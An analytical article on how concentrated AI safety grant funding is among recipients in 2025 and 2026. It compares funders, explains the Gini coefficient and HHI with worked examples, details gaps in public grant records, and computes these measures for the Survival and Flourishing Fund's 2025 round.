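# How AI safety grant money is distributed among its recipients: what public grant records show

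## What does it mean to say that AI safety grants are concentrated?

AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, either through misuse or because nobody can control them. Companies and governments fund part of the work. Philanthropic grants pay for research groups outside the AI companies, policy institutes, training courses, fellowships, events, and the living costs of people who leave another job to retrain. These grants vary widely in size. BlueDot Impact, a training organization that began making grants at scale in 2026, gives grants as small as $100. In the same year, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), the largest funder in the field, approved $160 million for one new research organization, Resolution.

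Recipient concentration is the degree to which a sum of grant money goes to only a few of its recipients. People use "concentrated" for several different complaints, and the standard measures can give opposite results for the same list of grants.

### The funders

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) summarizes who funds AI safety as of November 1, 2026, and describes many of its numbers as best guesses. The table shows the funders for which the bulletin has a 2025 total. The averages are simple division.

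| Funder | What it is | Given in 2025 | Grants in 2025 | Average grant | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Gives mainly the money of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | $409m | 232 | $1.8m | $1bn |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to large donors | $60m | – | – | $200m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | Organizes grant rounds, funded mainly by Jaan Tallinn | $35m | 88 | $390,000 | $64m |
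| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit | $30m | – | – | $100m |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Multi-donor fund for urgent gaps | about $15m | – | – | $40m |
| Schmidt Sciences | Science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10m | 27 | $370,000 | $20m |
| Manifund | Open platform where donors pick projects | $6m | 144 | $41,000 | $8m |
| Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) | Made mostly small grants from 2017 until it closed in 2026 | $1.2m | 20 | $58,000 | $4m, with its successor |

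Several new funders join them in 2026. Manifund expects the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, to give about $250m, and the Astralis Foundation, which pools money from donors in several countries, to give $100m. It also expects $45m from Lightcone Commons, a new grant round on the SFF model, $11m from BlueDot and about $10m from the GTR AI Safety Fund in Berlin. These figures are plans, targets and extrapolations, so the 2026 column is less reliable than the 2025 one.

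The rows are not strictly comparable either. Coefficient's $409m is the total of two funds' public grant lists, and one of those funds covers global catastrophic risks more broadly. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives its commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding as $168m in 2024 and $351m in 2025, and Coefficient expects more than $1bn in 2026. SFF also supports other causes. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, which sorted SFF's grantees by their websites, put the AI share at about 86%. Some money appears twice because funders give to one another.

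Still, no plausible correction changes the order of magnitude. The 2025 column totals roughly $566m, a little over 70% of it from Coefficient, so any measure that pools all the funders will mostly reflect Coefficient's grants. A fund like the LTFF can make all its grants to unknown people with almost no effect on the field's totals by dollar.

### Size, age and type

Someone who calls AI safety funding concentrated may mean that a few recipients get most of the money, that the money goes to organizations that have been around for years, or that institutions get nearly all of it and people working on their own get almost none.

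The answers can differ. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant ever, $160m, went to Resolution, a new organization. The grant makes the money more concentrated by size, but it also raises the share that goes to newcomers. Whether Resolution counts as new is debatable. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) reports that it later merged with Timaeus, a research group that got started with $143,000 from four donors on Manifund in August 2023. Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, is a more typical recipient. It is an established grantee, and Coefficient's grantmakers recommended $68m for it over three years, more than double the support of the previous four years.

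Concentration by recipient type is also different from concentration by grant size. The LTFF's successor, described on EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* page, makes early-stage grants to individuals, new organizations, and existing organizations that are starting something new, and grants to all three typically fall between $10,000 and $150,000. A list of such grants could look very equal by size and still go entirely to institutions, or entirely to individuals.

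People suspect that AI safety grants are concentrated mostly because evaluating proposals takes staff time. Someone has to read each proposal, look into the people behind it and write a recommendation, and a $30,000 grant may need nearly as much of this work as a $3 million one. A funder with plenty of money but few staff could therefore drift toward large grants to organizations it already knows, even if it never decided that small or new organizations were worse.

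Funders say they are short of staff. Coefficient Giving describes staff time as the main limit on scaling its impact. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 post advertising jobs on its AI teams, said that a new grantmaker would likely move more than $30m in the first year. *We're building grantmaking.ai*, the announcement of a new funding platform, described its grants of $5,000 to $50,000 as a size that big funders cannot serve. Before it closed, the LTFF made a similar point about Open Philanthropy, whose AI safety grants tended to range from the high hundreds of thousands of dollars to the low millions. These remarks are a good reason to look at the grant records, but they are weak evidence of what the records contain because all of the writers had jobs to fill or a fund to promote.

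The amount of grant money may also grow quickly. KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the AI company Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. No one knows how much of that will go to AI safety.

### What a grant list records

Every count of recipients depends on how it treats fiscal sponsors, regranting, and commitments. A fiscal sponsor is a charity that receives and administers money for projects or people that lack charitable status; *Find funding fast* mentions Manifund doing this for a partner's grant program. Regranting means using one funder's money to make grants to others. A commitment is money a funder has promised, often for several years or on conditions, while a disbursement is money it has paid out.

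Regranting can make the same money look concentrated in one funder's records and widely spread in another's. In 2025 Coefficient gave BlueDot $25.6m in general support over three years. By November 2026 BlueDot had itself made 1,276 grants worth $9.15m, by Manifund's count. Other donors may have funded some of these grants, but some of the money may well be Coefficient's, whose list shows one large recipient where BlueDot's shows more than a thousand small ones. The timing of records also affects how concentrated grants look. If Coefficient records Epoch's $68m in the year of the decision, that year looks more concentrated than it would if the money were counted as Epoch spent it.

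### The measures

Suppose five recipients get $50m, $20m, $15m, $10m and $5m. The total is $100m, so each amount is also a percentage share.

The simplest measure is the top-ten share, the percentage of all the money that goes to the ten largest recipients:

top-ten share = 100 × (money to the ten largest recipients) / (all the money)

With only five recipients, this measure is 100% however the money is divided, which is a weakness. The largest recipient's share, 50%, is more informative here.

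The Gini coefficient measures inequality, from 0 when all recipients get the same to nearly 1 when one gets everything. *Trends in the production of scientific data analysis resources*, a study of where biomedical publications come from, gives a formula that works directly on a sorted list. Put the n recipients in order from smallest to largest, write xᵢ for the amount in place i and μ for the average amount, and add up over all the places:

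G = Σ (2i − n − 1) xᵢ / (n² μ)

For five recipients, the factors in the bracket are −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4. The sum is −20 − 20 + 0 + 40 + 200 = 200, the denominator is 25 × 20 = 500, and the Gini is 0.40. A more intuitive method gives the same result. If we draw two recipients at random, allowing the same one twice, the average gap between their grants is $16m. Dividing this by $40m, which is twice the average grant, gives 0.40.

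With n recipients, this Gini cannot exceed 1 − 1/n, or 0.80 for five. *How Does National Scientific Funding Support Emerging Interdisciplinary Research*, a comparison of American and Chinese science grants, uses a normalized version that replaces n² μ with (n − 1) times the total and so can reach 1. This version turns the 0.40 into 0.50. With a hundred or more recipients, the two versions differ by about one percent at most, but for short lists it matters which one a paper uses.

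The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squared shares. With the shares sᵢ in percent, it runs from 0 to 10,000:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The index here is 2,500 + 400 + 225 + 100 + 25 = 3,250. The largest recipient holds half the money but accounts for 77% of the index, because squaring gives larger shares more weight. If the total were $1bn, a $160m grant would add 256 points by itself, while a $50,000 grant would add 0.000025.

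Few people have a feeling for what 3,250 points means, so it helps to convert the index into an effective number of recipients, which is one divided by the sum of squared shares when the shares are fractions:

effective number = 1 / (sum of squared shares) = 10,000 / HHI

That gives 3.1. The five unequal recipients are as concentrated, on this measure, as about three equal ones would be.

### What moves each measure

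Small changes to the example show how differently the measures behave.

| Case | Recipients | Largest share | Gini | HHI | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original five | 5 | 50% | 0.40 | 3,250 | 3.1 |
| Five equal grants of $20m | 5 | 20% | 0.00 | 2,000 | 5.0 |
| The original five, plus twenty grants of $50,000 | 25 | 49.5% | 0.87 | 3,186 | 3.1 |
| The original five, with the two largest merged | 4 | 70% | 0.50 | 5,250 | 1.9 |

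The third case matters most for AI safety. A funder adds $1m in small grants without taking money from any existing recipient. The Gini rises from 0.40 to 0.87, which suggests a far more unequal field, while the HHI falls slightly. Both results are correct. The Gini rises because many more recipients are now far below the average, and the HHI barely changes because the large recipients hold almost the same share as before.

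Something close to this happened in 2026. BlueDot made 17 small grants in 2025, and by November 2026 its running total of rapid grants had reached 1,181, worth $3.5m. That is well under one percent of what the main funders expect to give this year. If those grants are added to a database of the whole field, its Gini will rise sharply, but that won't mean small recipients have lost out. A Gini near 0.9 is also less unusual than it looks. *Trends in the production of scientific data analysis resources* found 0.91 for publications across biomedical institutions, compared with a range of 0.25 to 0.66 for income within countries.

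Conversely, the Gini in the second case is zero because the grants are equal, even though five recipients are very few to share $100m. The merger in the last case adds 2,000 points to the HHI, although the same people still have all the money. The same increase occurs when two projects share a fiscal sponsor and the list records only the sponsor.

In real grant data, too, whether funding looks concentrated can depend on the measure. *National Institutes of Health funding to neurosurgery departments, FY2015–FY2025* computed three measures for the same American university departments. The ten largest recipients held between 53.5% and 61.3% of the money over the period, which most people would call concentrated. The HHI stayed between 408 and 651, equivalent to an even split among roughly 15 to 25 departments, and the study places this in the conventionally unconcentrated range. The Gini stayed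 between 0.54 and 0.58. The HHI convention comes from the 2010 American merger guidelines, which set thresholds of 1,500 and 2,500 points to identify firms that might gain power over a market, and nobody has shown that these thresholds are meaningful for grantees.

Adding more measures would not settle how concentrated the grants are, because each measure gives more weight to some parts of the list than to others. *Inequalities in the distribution of National Institutes of Health research project grant funding* used both the standard deviation of the logarithm of funding, which is especially sensitive to differences among small and mid-sized grants, and the Theil index, which is more sensitive to the top. The top-ten share and the HHI are better for judging whether a few recipients hold most of the money. The Gini is more useful for comparing lists with a similar cutoff for small grants.

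All of these figures also leave out unsuccessful applicants, because grant lists include only the winners, and many funders' lists [omit some of those](#). The first round of grantmaking.ai divided $1m among 33 projects out of 581 applications. If the 33 had received equal amounts, the Gini among them would be zero. Including the other 548 applications as zeros would raise it to 0.94, while the HHI would be 303 either way.

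## Which grants are on the public record?

Funders also leave some grantees off their public lists and add others months late. Each funder decides what to publish beyond what tax law requires, so the lists differ in what each entry contains and in how much they omit. How these gaps affect how concentrated the funding appears depends mostly on whether the missing grants are larger or smaller than the listed ones.

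### Coefficient Giving

Each of Coefficient's funds has its own database. The $409m counted for 2025 comes from two funds, the Navigating Transformative AI Fund (189 grants worth $324.3m) and the broader Global Catastrophic Risks (GCR) Opportunities Fund (43 grants worth $85.0m). Each row lists a grant's title, recipient, amount and month. Until mid-2025, the funder also wrote a page about most grants, with a short summary of the grantee's work.

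According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, the databases contain the vast majority of grants. Entries typically appear within a few months, though some appear only after the grantee has announced the grant. Coefficient Giving's *Public Frequently Asked Questions Institutions*, a guide for grantees, suggests that a grant normally becomes public only after Coefficient has paid it, so a large grant can be approved and well known in the field before it appears in the database.

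A few grants never appear on the public record. Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages*, an earlier version of the policy, gives examples: grantees in countries whose governments target people who run charitable projects, grantees who work on contentious political issues and don't want to help their opponents prepare, and grantees who ask for privacy. AI regulation has become politically contentious, so policy grants are probably missing more often than grants for technical research. Since 2023, most pages about grants to individuals have also left out the person's name.

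Some rows cover several recipients. Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Support — Situational Awareness Research*, a copy of one Coefficient entry, describes three grants for research led by Owain Evans on whether machine learning models have situational awareness. The money went to three charities, but the row names only AI Safety Support. The description gives a total of $408,971 and the row gives $444,000, presumably because somebody updated the amount in September 2025 but not the description. Longterm Wiki's *Study and Training Related to AI Policy Careers — Scholarship Support* covers an unstated number of scholarship holders in a single row.

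Rows like these make the money look more concentrated than it was. When rows for individuals omit their names, grouping those rows together overstates concentration by creating one large imaginary recipient. Counting each row separately may understate it by treating one person with several grants as several people.

The amounts need checking as well. Open Philanthropy recorded a grant to the Cambridge AI Safety Hub, a network of students and professionals, as £298,384, or about $589,903. That implies an exchange rate of almost two dollars to the pound, last seen in 2008. The page has a note about an update in May 2025, so the most likely explanation is that the dollar figure includes a later top-up and the pound figure doesn't.

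### How much of Coefficient's money is missing?

Coefficient Giving reported committing $351m in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, which is $27m more than its database lists for the whole AI fund. Some of the fieldbuilding money may be in the GCR Opportunities Fund, so the difference does not prove that grants are missing.

That explanation fails for 2026. Coefficient committed $352m in August alone, but the two funds' listed grants for the entire year totaled $286.9m in Manifund's November count. Even if every listed grant dated from August, $65m would still be missing, and the real gap must be much larger.

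Manifund identified three of the missing grants: the $160m for Resolution, more than $70m over two years for Redwood Research, a technical research lab, and $10m for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. Together they come to at least $240m, as much as all 75 grants the AI fund lists for 2026 combined. With them included, these three recipients get about half of the money. A top-ten share or HHI for 2026 computed from the database alone will therefore be far too low.

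Outsiders know about these three missing grants because Coefficient announced them. Nobody announces a $40,000 grant, so the database may also lack many small grants without outsiders noticing, but these would hardly change the top-ten share or the HHI.

Totals for past years can also change depending on when the list is downloaded. In the two weeks to October 1, 2026, the GCR Opportunities Fund's total for 2025 fell from $97.0m to $85.0m, which suggests that Coefficient had re-dated or reclassified some grants. Over the next two weeks, the same fund's 2026 total rose by $1.2m as another grant appeared. One commenter on *Historical EA funding data* (2025), a set of charts of funding in the effective altruism community, considered the figures for the latest year too noisy to interpret because they depended heavily on when each organization published its grants.

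### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

The Survival and Flourishing Fund keeps one table of the grants it has recommended since 2019. Each row lists the round, the funder, the organization, the amount, the receiving charity and the purpose. The table gives no date apart from the round, and no cause area. The stated purpose is usually general support.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* breaks down in a table the $34.33m that SFF recommended that year. The table is unusually complete for a funder of this size, but it lists recommendations, some of which never become payments. Matching pledges, which Jaan Tallinn pays only if the recipient raises money elsewhere, made up $9.71m (28%) of the total. Several of the largest recipients have such pledges. The entire $1.6m for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety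 organizations, is conditional. If recipients fail to claim many of the pledges, the payments will probably be less concentrated than the recommendations.

SFF also makes quick grants between rounds, called Speculation Grants, which cause a smaller error in the other direction. When a Speculation Grant exceeds the later recommendation, the recipient keeps the larger sum, but the table shows the smaller one. For example, the table lists $383,000 for the Secure AI Project, which had already received a Speculation Grant of $520,000. Across the 2025 round, the excess was $0.59m, less than 2% of the total.

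The table's format is a bigger problem for anyone who processes it by computer. Dustin Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a funder in 2026, and the table puts both men's money in one cell. The cell for Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the LessWrong forum and was one of the round's largest recipients, lists $178,000 from Tallinn, a $493,000 matching pledge and $3,011,000 from Moskovitz. A script that reads only the first number would record 5% of the total.

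Other rows are ambiguous. A few have "N/A" or "Pledged" where the receiving charity should be. One $100,000 grant from 2024, for work on hardware controls for AI chips, appears twice with identical details and could be two payments or a duplicate. The table and the 2025 announcement also differ in places. For example, a $100,000 grant goes to "Epistemic Garden" in one and the "Open Memetics Institute" in the other, though the receiving charity is the same.

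SFF continues to edit its results after publishing them. The total for its 2026 main round fell from $64.58m to $63.13m in about two weeks, according to Manifund. SFF also withdrew one recommendation to a researcher and removed its row from the results, although the researcher had already received a Speculation Grant. At the start of November, SFF still had not published three themed rounds from the same year.

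### Smaller grants

The LTFF's grants are in a database that covers all of EA Funds. *EA Funds has a public grants database* explains that each row lists the fund, the grantee, the amount and a summary of the project. The database replaced long reports in which fund managers gave their reasons for each grant, because those reports took too much time and came out late. The managers hoped that new entries would appear soon after each payment, but EA Funds did not add seven LTFF grants from the first quarter of 2026 until the second half of October.

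Some LTFF grantees choose to keep their grants off the public record. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (*April 2023*, 2023) reported that the fund had paid out $12.16m in 327 grants, and that 52 grantees, who received $1.41m in total, had asked for no public report. Their grants averaged about $27,000, compared with $39,000 for the others.

Manifund has the most open records, because projects raise money in public on its site. Its *Where regrantors give* lists every grant from its regranting program, in which chosen experts each get a budget to give away. It gives the expert, amount, project and reasoning for 331 grants worth $5.1m. This openness biases any merged database, because Manifund is small but contributes nearly all its grants, while some much larger funders contribute almost none. Small recipients are therefore overrepresented, which raises the number of recipients and tends to raise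 the Gini.

BlueDot publishes undated running totals for its rapid grants and career transition grants, but no total for its newer seed grants. Its searchable list of rapid grants is well behind the running total.

For Coefficient, the LTFF and BlueDot, we can compare the listed grants with those known to be missing. The Coefficient row uses the three missing grants that Manifund identified. For the LTFF and BlueDot rows, we subtracted what each funder lists from a larger total it gives elsewhere.

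| Public list | Listed grants | Average | Missing grants | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient's AI fund, 2026 | 75 ($240.6m) | $3.2m | at least 3 ($240m) | $80m |
| LTFF, all years | 700 ($30.6m) | $44,000 | 123 ($4.9m) | $40,000 |
| LTFF, 2026 only | 13 ($0.69m) | $53,000 | 5 ($0.83m) | $166,000 |
| BlueDot rapid grants | 851 ($2.09m) | $2,500 | 330 ($1.41m) | $4,300 |

Over the LTFF's whole history, the missing grants are about as large as the listed ones, so leaving them out should barely affect how unequal its grants look. The LTFF's 2026 list is much less reliable because more than half the money is missing, though there are so few grants that one or two large ones could account for that. BlueDot's 330 missing grants add up to very little money, but they could have gone to as many as 330 recipients who aren't listed. Omitting those recipients would make a Gini for the whole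 field too low and leave the HHI almost unchanged.

### The Future of Life Institute and US tax filings

The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy organization that also makes grants, publishes a page listing its grants for each year. The 2025 page came out in July 2026, so an analyst studying 2025 grants that spring would not have found the list. The page shows eight grants worth a total of $7.08m. The largest was $2.3m to the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, and the smallest was $129,000.

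Tax filings fill some of the gaps, but slowly. Form 990 is the annual return that tax-exempt organizations in the United States file with the Internal Revenue Service. A public charity uses it to list each American organization it gave more than $5,000, with the amount and purpose. For grants to individuals, the charity reports only the number of recipients and the total amount. The return is due four and a half months after the end of the financial year, and a charity can get a six-month extension. A grant from January 2025 may therefore not become public until November 2026.

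These forms omit the smallest recipients and the names of individuals, so a Gini coefficient calculated from them will usually be too low. The forms also give little information about funders based outside the United States, such as Macroscopic in Switzerland or Astralis in Britain and Sweden.

### Funders that publish little

Several large funders itemize little or nothing. Manifund collected what there is:

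- Longview Philanthropy gives a figure for only one of its funds: the Frontier AI Fund supported 18 organizations in its first nine months.
- Macroscopic's grants range from $100,000 to $15m.
- The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) reports more than 150 grants since September 2023. Only those it makes through Manifund are visible one by one: 17 grants worth $1.75m in 2025, out of an estimated $15m.
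- Astralis names some grantees, but its website has no totals. The best figures come from a job advertisement, which mentions more than $30m for more than 15 grantees in its first 18 months.
- The OpenAI Foundation said in June 2026 that it was finalizing more than $130m in AI resilience grants. By November 1 it had published no list.

Schmidt Sciences lists 21 projects in its second group of AI safety grants but gives neither a total nor an award date for them. Lightcone Commons had published no results from its first round by November 1, although one recipient, Manifold Markets, had already announced its $275,000 grant.

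Longview, Macroscopic and AISTOF together gave about $105m in 2025, nearly a fifth of the $566m that Manifund's main table shows for that year. The problem will grow if the plans for 2026 hold, because those three, Astralis and the OpenAI Foundation would then give about $690m, more than a third of that year's total.

It is hard to say which way this biases the results. The public record understates concentration if Longview and Macroscopic mostly support organizations that already get millions from Coefficient, and overstates it if they look for groups that Coefficient has passed over. We can't tell which is true from the range of Macroscopic's grant sizes, because even a $15m grant could go to a new organization that nobody else funds.

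### Trace

The most ambitious attempt to merge these records is Trace, a database Manifund launched in August 2026 after its staff kept running into questions such as how much an organization had raised and when. According to *Announcing Trace*, the database then covered $2.8bn of AI safety funding going back to 2003, with more than 4,500 grants, 700 funders and 1,800 recipients. Manifund's *Trace* has separate pages for grants, funders, recipients and charts, and anyone can download the data.

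Automated programs collect most of the records from funders' websites. Manifund lists each source with the date of its last update. The sources include Coefficient, SFF, EA Funds, BlueDot and the Future of Life Institute, as well as Form 990 filings, an archived copy of the defunct FTX Future Fund's website, and disclosures by recipients. They also include the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, so an analyst who wants only philanthropic money has to exclude its grants.

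Some sources overlap. Trace draws on both SFF's table and Tallinn's own list of donations, which can describe the same gift in different words. An undetected duplicate inflates the recipient's total. Inconsistent names make a recipient look smaller by splitting its grants across several entries. SFF's table alone lists "Center for AI Safety", "Center for AI Safety (CAIS)" and "Center for AI Safety, Inc.", which count as three recipients unless somebody matches them.

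Trace also contains many grants for animal welfare and other causes, because they came with the data from Coefficient and EA Funds. To count only AI safety grants, a user has to rely on cause tags. AI assigned most of these, and Manifund warns that they may be inaccurate. SFF's rows must be especially hard to tag, since they often contain little beyond an organization's name and "General support". One wrong tag on a $20m grant could visibly change the top-ten share, though errors on small grants will have little effect.

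Vipul Naik's Donations List Website preceded Trace and supplies some of its records. According to Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving*, the website covers $72.8bn in donations by more than 75 donors between 1969 and 2023. At Naik's request, Trace notes that this data is preliminary and not fully vetted. Other merged databases have had early problems. When the *EA Grants Database* appeared, one commenter noticed that its smallest grants looked like parsing errors, and another found that Coefficient's most recent grants were missing. Its creator fixed both problems, but spurious tiny grants can raise a Gini coefficient without anyone noticing.

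Trace has also changed quickly. By November 1 it covered $3.5bn and more than 4,900 grants. Judging by the rounded published totals, the added grants averaged well over $1m each, compared with about $620,000 for the grants at launch. The earliest dated grant is now from 2007 instead of 2003, so Manifund must also have removed or re-dated some old records.

Trace includes estimates, marked as such, for funders that don't report their grants. These are sensible for measuring how much money the field receives, but much less suitable for measuring how concentrated that money is among recipients, because an estimate of a fund's total doesn't show who received it. Trace lists $47m for AISTOF over all years in 49 records, but itemizes only 9% of that money. The rest is mostly lump sums that stand for perhaps a hundred or more grants.

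Treating a lump sum as a grant to one recipient makes concentration look too high. Counted this way, Longview's $60m for 2025 would be 10.6% of the year's $566m and would add 112 points to the HHI. Divided equally among 18 organizations that received nothing else, the same money would add only 6 points.

Calculating a range is safer than dropping the lump sums. Dropping them avoids the imaginary recipient, but it treats the remaining money as if it were the whole field. Without Longview, Macroscopic and AISTOF, the 2025 total is about $461m. Suppose the ten largest recipients got half of that. Their share of all the money would be 41% if they got none of the other $105m, and 59% if they got all of it.

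## How concentrated was one fully published funding round?

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) 2025 round has few of these gaps. SFF published 88 recommendations with their amounts, which add up to the $34,334,950 total it announced. We can therefore compute every measure without guessing at missing grants, though one round can't represent the whole field, since SFF gave only about 6% of the $566m counted for 2025. SFF doesn't publish these measures, so we calculated all the figures below from its lists.

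### How the round sets its amounts

Twelve evaluators, whom SFF calls Recommenders, took part in 2025. For each application, a Recommender draws a curve, called a marginal utility function, that gives the value of the next dollar at each level of funding. The first $100,000 for a two-person project might be worth a great deal and the second very little, while the curve for a large laboratory might fall more slowly. Money goes first to the application where the next dollar is worth most, then to others as further funding for that application becomes less valuable. Jaan Tallinn, the funder, draws similar curves for the Recommenders to determine how much money each one directs, and he can adjust the final amounts.

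Six Recommenders worked in the Main Track, three in the Freedom Track, and three in the Fairness Track. The Freedom Track is for ways to avoid concentrations of authority, and the Fairness Track is for ways to use AI to help people with little power. The software also created a "Synthetic Mean Recommender" by averaging everyone's curves with equal weight. A recipient's total is the sum of the recommendations from the three tracks and this average.

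Falling marginal-value curves tend to spread money out, because even an excellent organization becomes a worse use of the next dollar as its grant grows. But other parts of the process can produce large grants when only a few people are enthusiastic. SFF designed the process to favor projects that at least one Recommender is excited about over projects that everyone mildly likes. Ovelle Bio, a fertility company, got $667,000 although at least two Recommenders publicly disendorsed the grant. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) got $1.607m, of which $1.561m came from the Freedom Track's three Recommenders.

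The largest recipients differed greatly between tracks, which made the round as a whole less concentrated. The ten largest recipients in the Main Track got 57% of its $14.97m in recommended grants, and the ten largest in the Freedom Track got 50% of its $13.99m. Only two organizations, the AI Policy Institute and Palisade Research, were in both groups of ten. For the whole round, the top-ten share was 38%. Combining tracks can never raise this share above the weighted average of the tracks' separate shares, but it would have stayed close to that average if the same organizations had been the largest recipients in each track.

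### The calculation

The mean recommendation was $390,000 and the median about $240,000. The smallest was $15,950, for the Millennium Project. The ten largest were:

| Recipient | Work | Amount | Share | Points in the HHI | Of which matching pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Forecasts of AI development | $2,035,000 | 5.9% | 35.1 | $500,000 |
| AI Policy Institute | Polling and policy | $1,635,000 | 4.8% | 22.7 | – |
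| MIRI | Research and advocacy | $1,607,000 | 4.7% | 21.9 | $1,607,000 |
| SecureDNA | Screening of DNA orders | $1,500,000 | 4.4% | 19.1 | – |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | Online forum and event venue | $1,311,000 | 3.8% | 14.6 | $650,000 |
| Palisade Research | Demonstrations of dangerous AI behavior | $1,133,000 | 3.3% | 10.9 | $1,123,000 |
| RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center | Policy research | $1,022,000 | 3.0% | 8.9 | $22,000 |
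| PIBBSS | Fellowships and research | $1,014,000 | 3.0% | 8.7 | $994,000 |
| FAR AI | Technical research and events | $919,000 | 2.7% | 7.2 | $719,000 |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | Support for journalists | $783,000 | 2.3% | 5.2 | $200,000 |

Together they got $12.96m:

top-ten share = 100 × 12.959 / 34.335 = 37.7%

If all 88 grants had been equal, ten recipients would have received 11.4% of the money. The 44 recipients with the smallest grants got $5.2m, or 15.1%.

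The HHI is the sum of the squares of the recipients' percentage shares, so the AI Futures Project's 5.927% adds 35.1 points. The ten largest recipients contribute 154 points, the next 34 contribute 74, and the smaller half of the list contributes only 6.5. The total is 235, so the effective number of recipients is 10,000 / 235, or about 43, roughly half the number that received money.

In the formula for the Gini coefficient, the factor (2i − n − 1) runs from −87 for the Millennium Project to 87 for the AI Futures Project. Multiplying each amount by its factor and adding up gives $1,532m. The denominator, n²μ, is the same as the number of recipients times the total, so it is 88 × $34.335m, or $3,021m:

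G = 1,532 / 3,021 = 0.51

Put differently, two recipients picked at random would differ by about $396,000 on average, slightly more than the mean grant.

Whether this counts as concentrated depends on the comparison. SFF's round looks fairly even next to the example from medical research, American university neurosurgery departments. Their Gini was slightly higher (0.54 to 0.58), but the ten largest departments held more than half the money. No recipient in SFF's round reached 6% of the total, and the tenth-largest got only $6,000 more than the eleventh, the Foundation for American Innovation.

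The calculation treats each line as a separate named recipient. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's rules allow a large organization to submit several applications if each is for a distinct project. Two organizations appeared twice: the Agent Foundations Field Network got $165,000 and $79,000, and Rethink Priorities got $166,000 and $28,000. Merging these lines adds 0.3 points to the HHI. Grouping all the lines by receiving charity makes a much bigger difference.

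### How the budget affects the result

SFF's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) uses the same Recommenders' curves to simulate the distribution of an extra $5m and an extra $15m. In the $15m scenario, METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, gains the most, with $1.21m on top of its $548,000. It would have risen from outside the top ten to one of the largest recipients.

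SFF left out the smallest increases, so the published additions come to $14.2m rather than $15m. Adding them to the real recommendations would lower the top-ten share from 37.7% to about 35%. About a tenth of the extra money would go to four recipients that got nothing in the real round. Most of the rest would increase grants already recommended.

This simulation covers one fund and a fixed set of applicants. For the last $10m, SFF had to extrapolate how much Tallinn would defer to each Recommender. The simulation is still useful evidence that a bigger budget need not go mainly to the largest recipients.

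### Leaving out other causes

Some of the $34.3m went to causes other than AI safety. The analysis that sorted the grantees by their websites gave each organization one or two cause areas. Organizations that clearly worked mainly on AI got $28.2m, and including those that did some AI work brings the total to $30.6m. The 86% AI share uses the midpoint of these two totals, $29.4m. Biosecurity was the next-largest cause, at about $2.6m.

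Of the ten largest recipients, only SecureDNA clearly belongs to another cause. Without it, the Foundation for American Innovation moves into the top ten, and the ten together get $12.24m. If all ten count as mainly AI organizations, that is 40% of the broader AI total and 43% of the narrower one.

The other measures require deciding whether to include each grant. Six are easy to exclude: SecureDNA, SecureBio and Panoplia Laboratories work on biological threats, Ovelle Bio on fertility, the Vitalism Charity Project on longevity, and the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters on food supply after catastrophes. Removing them leaves 82 recipients and $31.1m, raises the HHI from 235 to 252, and lowers the Gini from 0.51 to 0.50. The changes are small because the six grants include both small and large ones, ranging from $30,000 to $1.5m.

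A narrower scope could matter more. The remaining list still includes journalism, polling, forecasting and much policy work, and limiting it to technical research would remove several of the largest recipients.

### Money that depends on other donors

Recipients had to raise outside money by a deadline to collect the round's $9.7m of matching pledges. *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* explains that applicants opt in to receive some or all of their funding this way. One aim of matching is to let other donors influence how much a grantee gets.

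Each recipient chose its matching rate, from $0.25 to $4 of Tallinn's money for every outside dollar. The Flourishing Future Foundation chose a rate of 3, so raising $90,000 would release its full $270,000. FAR AI chose 0.25 and had to raise almost $2.9m to collect $719,000. To collect all 29 pledges itemized in the 2025 announcement, worth $8.83m in total, recipients needed about $15.4m from other donors.

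SFF's algorithm gave applicants who accepted pledges a boost that took into account the outside money they would have to raise. An organization confident of raising millions anyway could therefore gain by choosing a low rate, even though low rates look like a bad deal for the recipient. This probably favored organizations with existing donors, and it makes pledged dollars hard to compare with ordinary ones.

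The ten largest recipients also account for most of the pledged money, $5.8m of the $9.39m itemized in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's running table of all its grants. The table's pledge total is higher than the announcement's because some amounts differ. MIRI's pledge, for example, is $1.607m in the table and $1.392m in the announcement. Pledges make up 45% of the ten largest recipients' money, compared with 17% for everyone else, so the round might look less concentrated if nobody collected a pledge.

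Without the itemized pledges, the round would look slightly more concentrated. The total falls to $24.9m, the top-ten share rises to 40.3%, the Gini to 0.53 and the HHI to 262. MIRI drops out, while Palisade is left with $10,000 and PIBBSS with $20,000. Organizations that ranked just below them, with grants of $667,000 to $777,000, move into the top ten. The AI Policy Institute has no pledge, so its funding stays the same while its share of the total rises from 4.8% to 6.6%.

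So which recipients are largest depends heavily on the pledges, though the overall concentration does not. Without the pledges, five of the original top ten (MIRI, Palisade, PIBBSS, FAR AI and Tarbell) would lose their places. The last deadline was September 30, 2026, but SFF's table still gives the amounts pledged rather than the amounts collected, so the true distribution of payments is unknown.

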